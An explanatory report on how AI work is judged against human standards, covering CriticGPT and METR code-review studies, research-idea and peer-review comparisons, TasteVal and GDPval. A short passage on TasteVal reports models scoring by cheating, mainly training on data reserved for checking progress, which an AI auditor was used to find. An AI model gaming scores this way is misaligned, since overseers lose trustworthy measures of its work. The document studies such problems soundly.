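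The function will open `/safedir-old/passwords.txt`, which is in a different folder, because the path starts with `/safedir`. A hurried reviewer misses this and approves the change because the tests pass and the last line reads almost like the original request. A developer who trained a model on this reviewer's approval, as Wen and colleagues did with human judgments of programs, would reward the mistake.

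Another reviewer has help from CriticGPT, the model that McAleese and colleagues trained to criticise code. Its critique of ChatGPT's function includes a correct warning that `startswith` is insecure, because an attacker could use a similarly named folder or a symbolic link (a file that points to another file). The suggested replacement is `commonpath`, which compares whole folder names. The critique also lists opening files in read-only mode and printing error messages as problems, which McAleese and colleagues concede is overstated. The reviewer has to work out which complaint matters, and someone who has seen many fussy critiques might dismiss them all, including the valid warning.

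Even a reviewer who picks the right complaint can leave a security hole by pasting in the suggested fix. `commonpath` deals with `/safedir-old`, but `abspath` tidies the text of a path without following links, so a link inside `/safedir` that points to a password file would still pass the check. Preventing this requires `realpath`, which follows the link to the real file before the check. The table shows which requests each version would allow.

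| Requested file | Correct answer | Original | With `commonpath` | With `commonpath` and `realpath` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `/etc/passwd` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `/safedir-old/passwords.txt` | Refuse | **Allow** | Refuse | Refuse |
| `/safedir/link`, pointing to `/etc/passwd` | Refuse | **Allow** | **Allow** | Refuse |

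A test suite with all five rows catches both faults in a fraction of a second, and will catch them again if someone reintroduces them. But someone has to think of the last two rows. Random inputs would be a poor substitute, because if a testing program built paths at random from 30 characters, only about one in 656 billion would start with `/safedir`. Programs that make small changes to valid paths would find the fault much sooner.

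Even in the last version, someone who can write to the folder could replace a harmless file with a link after the code checks the file but before it opens it. An ordinary test would almost never hit that moment, though an experienced security reviewer would know to look for this flaw.

### AI changes that passed their tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human review. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. The function's human author had written 26 tests for it, some with family emoji and Hindi words. The model didn't see the tests, and it passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time.

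METR's staff then read 15 of the model's changes, four of which had passed their tests, and found none of them ready to merge. Every change had at least three of the five kinds of problem they looked for.

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Important parts untested | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
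| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were reasonably good at identifying changes that worked, although one of the four that passed still had a fault in its core function. In other respects, passing changes were about as bad as failing ones. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make a passing change fit to merge, a third of the time the original task took, so the model's work had some value.

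Four passing changes are a very small sample. Even if half of all such changes were fit to merge, four would include none about 6% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, didn't maintain the projects themselves, and had no human-written changes to judge by the same standard.

METR (2026) dealt with most of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, which were mixed in with the AI changes. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which. The main results cover the 265 AI changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

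Maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes (32 of 47). For the AI models, they accepted changes on only a third to a half as many tasks as passed the tests. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half the AI changes that had passed the tests.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each change they rejected: it had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions, it broke something elsewhere in the project, or it didn't properly fix the problem. The last two are serious because the tests were supposed to catch them. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes with faults in their core function. Claude Sonnet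 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

A single rejection by an expert is weak evidence that code is bad. Maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which the same projects had once accepted. They rarely thought the human code was far off, and on average they judged it 90% of the way to being fit to merge. METR takes this as a sign that maintainers' decisions on the final details are partly subjective. Standards may also have risen since the original merge, or maintainers may have been more cautious because they couldn't run the tests themselves.

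The allowance for this strictness is uncertain. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% could score anywhere from 42% to 62% after the allowance. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but it is too small to explain the gap between tests and maintainers. METR found a gap in all three projects, of 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

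The comparison between human and AI code is less fair than the comparison between tests and maintainers. The human changes were finished versions that programmers had usually had a chance to revise after comments, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the complaints about style. The study favored the models in one respect, because METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the 2025 sample.

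METR also found weak evidence that the gap was growing. Models' test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than their scores from maintainers, but the difference largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

### Paid reviewers against a model

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI compared AI and human reviews of the same code. Their study is more than two years old, and the AI reviewer, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family. But the study remains useful because they compared the reviews blind and knew of real faults in the code.

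To get those faults, OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these rankings with standard RLHF. To test CriticGPT on more natural mistakes, the researchers also used ChatGPT's own bugs, which earlier reviewers had caught.

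The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors read four critiques side by side, without knowing who had written them, and scored them from 1 to 7. On inserted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's 62.8% of the time, counting ties as half. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval for that figure. The more common 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%.

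Preference had some independent support here, because the models also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to their unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries. They think some people could surely have beaten the models. The result shows that a model could outperform the reviewers OpenAI was using, which mattered a good deal for OpenAI's training data but is weaker evidence about expert programmers.

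CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, and it raised more trivial complaints. In its critique of one short encryption program, at least one comment described a problem that didn't exist. A reviewer may spend half an hour establishing that nothing is wrong, or may "fix" code that worked.

The researchers could adjust this trade-off. CriticGPT produced up to 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code and kept the one with the highest total:

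total = reward + λ × number of passages criticised

The reward is the reward model's score, and λ sets how much extra credit a longer critique gets. Raising λ selects critiques that mention more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which λ would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process for each value.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, the resulting reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. The contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. The joint reviews covered serious problems about as thoroughly as CriticGPT alone, and much more thoroughly than a contractor working alone. On natural bugs, other contractors preferred the joint reviews to purely human ones 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for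 CriticGPT alone. Removing false complaints therefore seems to have done little for the overall ratings, though it would presumably help a programmer.

The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug. They also agreed more on overall quality when an inserted bug gave them a reference point. Models trained without the inserted bugs did much worse, and the researchers suspect the contractors' disagreement was the reason.

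McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% were marked down that far. Some of the difference arises because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Some contractors may also have lowered their ratings because they were persuaded by a mistaken critique. The results still suggest that the first reader missed a fair number of faults.

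Catching more bugs doesn't necessarily lead to better verdicts. In the paper's most direct test of whether a critic helps people decide correctly, contractors had 20 minutes to compare two solutions to a difficult programming competition problem, one that passed a full test suite and one that failed, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the model did not significantly improve their choices on these problems, which were hard enough for people to need help. The researchers had needed many attempts to get a single correct solution from ChatGPT, and they suspect that one quick critique was too weak to find the faults in the incorrect ones.

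The researchers in this experiment and METR's did not ask reviewers to guess whether a person or an AI had written what they were reading, so there is much less evidence on whether people can detect AI authorship in code than in essays. METR warns that its maintainers may have recognised typical AI mistakes or remembered the human changes from their own projects. Contractors comparing critiques also had a clue, because the models' critiques in OpenAI's training data were roughly twice as long as the human ones.

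CriticGPT's results are also a poor guide to AI code review in late 2026. CriticGPT read short pieces of Python and couldn't look at other files in a project. Coding agents now make changes across many files, which makes their work harder to review, but a critic built on a current model can look up how the rest of the project uses a function.

### Longer tasks and harder scoring

METR measures progress in programming with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person takes. METR has estimated it by fitting a curve to models' successes and failures, which can be written as:

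P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^β)

Here, t is the length of the task, T is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the chance of success is one half. If β were 1, the model would have an 80% chance of success on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

The horizon depends heavily on whether success means passing the tests or satisfying the maintainers. When METR applied this method to its 2026 review data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes by the first standard and about 8 minutes by the second. Both numbers are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks were of similar length, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

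Models have improved since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models from November and concludes that the models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon doubled about every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has now added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

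The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their exact length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. A measured horizon of ten hours, for example, might really be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

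Even a model with a time horizon of 24 hours wouldn't necessarily be able to replace a maintainer for three working days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human testers are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but have little background on each task. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time, and would know its unwritten rules. Many of the complaints about code quality were about those rules.

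Results from inside companies are lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work with horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and the companies' tasks and standards differ from METR's, so the ratios shouldn't be used to correct other results. But OpenAI and Newsroom America both report that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to check.

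METR has started to include work that tests can't score. In one task, models design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers judge the design. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two verdicts are hard to reconcile, though by either one the models are weaker at this task than at coding. The scores depend on the opinions of a small group of experts, and such opinions can be strict or inconsistent, as the maintainers' 68% shows. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

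## Research ideas and peer reviews: first impressions and later results

A reader can say whether a research proposal sounds new or exciting, but someone has to run the experiments to find out whether the idea works. Research is therefore a good field for comparing first impressions with results, though even a modest idea in computer science can take over a hundred hours to carry out.

### Forty-three ideas, before and after

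The best evidence comparing first impressions with later results comes from two Stanford studies. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 language technology researchers each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, for example to make them less biased or better at mathematics. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, produced 298 blind reviews.

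The team had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style to hide which ones came from AI. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI and human ideas apart were right only 50% of the time.

Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement, though that difference was significant in only some analyses. The two groups scored similarly for feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality.

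The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI proposals were about 30% longer, and the rewriting was meant to preserve their content. Reviewers didn't agree much. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and tested how well one half's ratings predicted which ideas the other half would rank near the top or bottom. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two large AI conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time.

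In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas worked by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose their topics but not their ideas. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours each, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas.

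| | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Carrying out the ideas removed the AI's advantage. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by almost two points, while those of the human ideas barely fell. AI ideas dropped significantly further on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but there were so few projects that their lead could be due to chance.

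Some of the fall in the AI ideas' scores may be unrelated to the experiments. The 24 AI ideas in the second study happened to have scored well with the first reviewers, averaging 6.00 for expected effectiveness compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas. A new panel that only reread the proposals might therefore have scored them slightly lower, but this would explain at most about half a point of the 1.9-point fall.

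### What readers of the proposals had missed

Reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether the methods would work, and many assumed they would. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing bias would be worth publishing anywhere, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and one AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out to be little better than simply prompting the model to show empathy.

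Reviewers also found problems in the finished projects that can be hard to see in a proposal. They complained that a method needed too much computing power, or that the researchers had compared it only with the weakest alternatives. Some of the AI proposals had included impractical studies. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out had an AI model rate the answers instead, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking human ratings. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way from six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving those six out didn't change the main result.

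The way the AI system chose its ideas probably made the gap larger. It generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and then ranked them with a model that the team had tested on predicting which papers a conference would accept. Such a ranking favours ideas that look like accepted papers. If it is only moderately accurate, many of the top ideas will be there because the model overrated them. The human writers submitted one idea each, and those ideas had not been through such a ranking.

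The first reviewers seem to have had similar tastes. Their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and barely with feasibility (0.10). But among the AI ideas, the proposals that had excited them most tended to become the less exciting projects.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so these studies are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) is more recent, but it compares AI ideas as a group with the range of ideas in published papers. This can show whether models keep proposing similar things, but not whether the proposals work. The Stanford studies' findings about reviewers may hold up better than their findings about the model, because someone reading a proposal still can't see its results, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

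### Paid experts against Claude

Before publishing a paper, a journal usually asks other researchers in the field to read the draft, suggest improvements and advise the editor. These peer reviews are judgments of quality. Someone comparing two of them has to decide which reviewer understood the paper better, and may not have read the paper carefully.

The most striking comparison so far is in a Harvard working paper, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). It used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before journal submission. These reviews were much better than ordinary ones, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high in quality. Unlike the comparison of ChatGPT with volunteer doctors on Reddit, this one was therefore not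 weakened by the human experts' haste.

In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript twice, once with rapidPeer's own instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. The main judge was GPT-5.5, a model from a different company. It compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

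In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one every time. It made this overall choice from the two reviews alone, without the manuscript, so it could not directly check whether a criticism was true. When King and Worthington later gave it the manuscripts too, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never preferred the human review in both presentation orders.

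An AI judge may rate AI reviews higher because of their prose style. King and Worthington tested this by having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and they also compared only reviews of similar length. The judge still rated the AI reviews higher in both tests, so style and length probably don't fully explain the result. The tests don't rule out that the judge and the model that wrote the reviews follow the same standard for a good review, such as covering every topic on a list, which experienced editors might not share.

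Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten pairs of reviews, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. They chose the AI's review in 26 of 30 judgments. If the judgments are independent, the 95% interval for that rate is about 70% to 95%, but if all three editors read the same ten pairs, the panel covers only ten manuscripts. Even so, the result would be very unlikely if the editors had no preference. It is good evidence that these editors preferred the AI's reviews, but the sample is too small to show in which fields, or on what kinds of paper, a human reviewer does better.

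The most useful finding for oversight comes from checking facts rather than asking about preferences. King and Worthington compared the reviews' claims with the manuscripts and found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews and invented no sources. If a reviewer complains that a paper omits its sample size and the sample size is on page four, the complaint is wrong, however wise the rest of the review sounds. But a low error rate doesn't show that a review is useful, since a reviewer can correctly list ten missing commas and still overlook the flaw that ruins the paper.

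Other recent comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington describe a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors of a cardiology journal read reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing the source of each review and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

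### One criticism at a time

Many earlier studies tested AI reviewers by checking whether they recommended the same papers as human reviewers did. This is a poor test because human recommendations are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, twice had two committees independently review some of the same submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

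Asking which of two whole reviews is better avoids that problem, but a vote for a review also counts in favour of any mistakes in it. Suppose one review makes five sound criticisms and falsely claims that the study had no control group, while another makes three sound criticisms and no mistakes. A judge may reasonably prefer the first. Rating each criticism separately would show which five to keep and which one to remove, and anyone who doubts the rating of the false claim can look for the control group in the paper.

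*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the manuscripts as they stood before peer review, with access to the supplementary files and code. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from the AI reviews and the official human reviews, about nine and a half minutes on each.

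The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they decided whether it was significant, and if it mattered at all, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. For example, one AI reviewer complained that a paper's program might fail when two inputs were nearly identical. The reviewer quoted the paper, the line of code that called a standard equation solver, and a warning in the solver's documentation. A scientist could agree that the weakness existed but consider it too minor to mention, and the separate ratings would record both opinions.

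GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three ratings, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from the best human, and all three beat the lowest-rated human on every measure. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

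Kim and colleagues told the models to make at most five criticisms and to attach quotations as evidence, which gave them an advantage over the journals' reviewers, who had no such instructions. The reviewers averaged 8.8 criticisms per review, and the models averaged 4.2. If we treat the composite as the share of criticisms that were good on all counts, GPT-5.2 made about 2.5 good criticisms per paper (0.60 × 4.2). A human reviewer with the best-rated reviewers' score and the average number of criticisms would have made about 4.2 good ones (0.482 × 8.8). An editor with little time might prefer the shorter list, but an author who wants to fix everything might prefer the longer one.

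That difference may help explain why GPT-5.2 looks less impressive when whole reviews are compared. According to *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the project's website, the model's full reviews matched or beat the best-rated human's on only 48.6% of papers. An overall win rate would therefore hide its better record on individual criticisms.

Rating single criticisms also showed that two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two humans. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had made, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel could help. Replacing three people with three models would reduce the variety of criticisms, and the third review would be unlikely to reveal a blind spot the models shared.

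King and Worthington's Harvard study found far fewer incorrect claims in AI reviews than in human ones, while Kim and colleagues found more incorrect criticisms from the models than from the best human reviewer. This apparent disagreement may be partly because King and Worthington tested Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the models in the other study. The two studies also used manuscripts from different fields, and Kim and colleagues compared the models with whichever human reviewer had done best on each paper.

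But the two studies may also have caught different mistakes. Checking a review against the manuscript will catch a false claim that the sample size was never reported. It is less likely to catch a complaint that a method is unsuitable when that method is standard in the subfield. Most of the models' incorrect criticisms came from three main weaknesses: poor knowledge of such conventions, losing track of long papers and their supplements, and exaggerating minor issues. An editor from a neighbouring field would probably not notice that a fluent complaint about a standard method was wrong.

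The scientists' ratings are still human judgments. The AI criticisms had a distinctive layout, with a claim followed by quotations, so raters could probably guess the source of many of them. Because all 82 papers later appeared in leading journals, the study can't show how well either kind of reviewer would spot a paper that should not be published.

### AI reviews at a working conference

For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one AI review alongside at least two human ones, before deciding which papers to accept. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that producing the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The conference labelled the AI reviews, so this was not a blind comparison, and the system didn't score the papers or recommend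 whether to accept them.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review, human or AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest leads were for finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). On the other three, respondents thought AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors of their own, and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions. This fits what the 45 scientists found, including the AI reviews' trivial complaints.

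Of the committee members who answered, 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Nearly as many, 46.6%, agreed that it had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching. The same review can do both, and a single preference score would not show either. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

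The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions about AI reviewing may have been more likely to respond. Authors may have favoured the AI reviews more than committee members did partly because a human reviewer could recommend rejecting their paper, while the AI reviewer could only offer advice. A blind comparison of reviews without recommendations would help to show whether authors preferred the AI reviews for their quality.

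Biswas and colleagues also inserted faults into published papers and tested whether the system found them. This check didn't depend on opinion because the researchers knew the right answers in advance, as with the bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted in code. The system caught substantially more faults than a language model given a simple request. However, artificial faults may be easier to find than the subtle mistakes that scientists make.

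### Advice to authors and decisions about publication

A review can help an author improve a paper and help an editor decide whether to publish it. Turner points out that King and Worthington's results apply only to helping authors. Whether a sound paper is important enough for a particular journal depends on what the journal's readers need, and Turner argues that an accountable person should make that decision.

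Jessica Hullman argues in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that no small, stable set of detectable signals separates good science from bad. If she is right, a checklist can't replace that person's judgment. An AI reviewer can reasonably flag a fake citation or missing data. But if it also rewards every paper that passes a particular robustness test, authors will put more effort into passing that test and less into things the test doesn't measure, such as better theory.

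Gans (2026) notes in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* that human reviewers who know which issues an AI report will cover may investigate different ones, even if they receive the report only after they have finished. He suggests that journals give the report to a random selection of reviewers and compare how much reviewers disagree when more or fewer of them have seen it. If disagreement drops sharply among reviewers who share a report, the journal has reason to ask whether they are repeating it. Journals could run this experiment without knowing how good the papers are.

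### Scoring research judgment by its results

King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved after revision, the most important result for a review meant to help authors. Even the Stanford execution study ended with ratings, although its reviewers could see experimental results when they gave them. A more direct approach is to let a model make research decisions, carry them out, and measure the results.

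*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and human experts choose experiments in AI research. Both worked on the same eight problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The person or model being tested decided which experiment to run, read the result and chose the next one. A separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the code without being told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. This kept programming skill from being mistaken for good judgment about experiments.

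Each attempt could use one high-end graphics processor for up to 40 hours. A program scored the final result on test data that the person or model under test never saw, so a persuasive description of an experiment couldn't raise the score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

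compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach score s / hours the model needed to reach score s

The multiplier is the processor time the expert took to reach the final score of whichever attempt did worse, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3, which corresponds to reaching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the best experts could be slight or very large. On average, its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

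The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of hours used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved mainly in how quickly they reach a good result, and less in how good their final result is.

These results don't contradict the Stanford finding that attractive AI ideas did badly when researchers carried them out. The models are about two years newer, and a bad idea does less harm in TasteVal. A model that proposes an impressive but useless experiment there loses some processor time, gets the disappointing result and can try something else. The AI system in the Stanford study got no feedback before settling on a proposal, and a researcher then spent weeks on it.

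Results can also mislead if someone finds a way to score highly without solving the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for this, confirmed its findings by hand and threw out the affected results. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the leading current models.

TasteVal also measures only part of what researchers mean by good taste. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and chose ones with quick feedback and a numerical score, which much research lacks. A scientist choosing a problem to work on for the next five years has neither, and colleagues who approve of the choice are judging it before seeing results, much like the readers of the Stanford proposals.

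## Professional work products: expert preference as a measure of AI ability

GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, relies on professionals' judgments because most office work has no test suite. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. The 44 occupations range from lawyers and nurses to concierges and private detectives. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, about 30 for each occupation.

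The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. They based the tasks on work they had done, and other experts reviewed each task about five times. OpenAI's results come from the 220 tasks it published, half of which would take a professional five hours or more.

### One task, from request to verdict

Patwardhan and colleagues give an example from a private golf club in Hawaii, where concierges handle bookings for new members who want to live on the property while they buy or build a house. The request is for a PDF that shows the team how to enter a booking correctly, with every step, screenshots, and a branded layout that works on paper and on screen. One attached Word file lists the steps, and another contains the screenshots.

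A professional and the model each make a PDF from the same files. A second professional from the same occupation compares the two without labels, says which is better and explains why in writing. Part of the comparison is checking, since a PDF that leaves out a step in the source Word file is wrong even if it looks good. Whether the layout looks professional is more a matter of taste, and the second professional has to cover both in a single verdict.

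Each model attempted every task three times, and three professionals judged each attempt, so each model received nine verdicts per task and 1,980 in total. When ties count as successes, a model with four wins, one tie and four losses for the golf-club PDFs would score five out of nine.

The win rate therefore estimates how often a professional will rate the model's work at least as highly as one colleague's. It doesn't measure how much of a concierge's job the model could do, because a concierge also has to work out what the document needs to cover and find the material. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. A win also doesn't show that the work is fit to use, since the colleague's version may have been poor too.

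### Scores since 2025

Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was the best score in the original paper, and newer models have left it far behind.

| Model | Reported | Wins or ties | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% | Industry professionals |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | Human experts |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | Not stated |
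| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | Not stated |

All of these figures come from OpenAI, including those for its competitors' models. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* credits the 70.9% to "expert human judges", but the announcements of the next two models, *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), do not say who or what did the judging. The 2026 scores could come from people, an automatic grader or both, which affects how far we can trust them.

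### How far the judges agree

Two experts who judged the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time. An expert and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed 66% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averaged:

agreement = 1 − |first judge's score − second judge's score|

A win and a tie thus count as half an agreement.

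A simplified calculation shows what 71% means for the results. Ignore ties, and suppose that one piece in each pair really is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives a q of about 0.82, so each expert would pick the worse piece nearly one time in five. Those mistakes pull win rates towards 50%. A model that really beat the professional on 60% of tasks would score about 56%, and one that did so on 55% would score about 53%, so the measured gap between them would be about three points instead of five.

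Small gaps can also arise by chance. If OpenAI still collects nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks, and all the verdicts are independent, two equally good models could easily differ by up to 2.3 points. GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 is therefore weak evidence that it does better work. The 12-point jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is too large to be explained by chance, though a change of judges could have contributed.

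The automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Choosing at random between two pieces would produce 50% agreement, so the grader's agreement above chance was about three quarters of the experts'. The grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often about the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers. The grader is therefore least reliable when comparing OpenAI's newest models with human experts, which is the comparison OpenAI would most like to automate.

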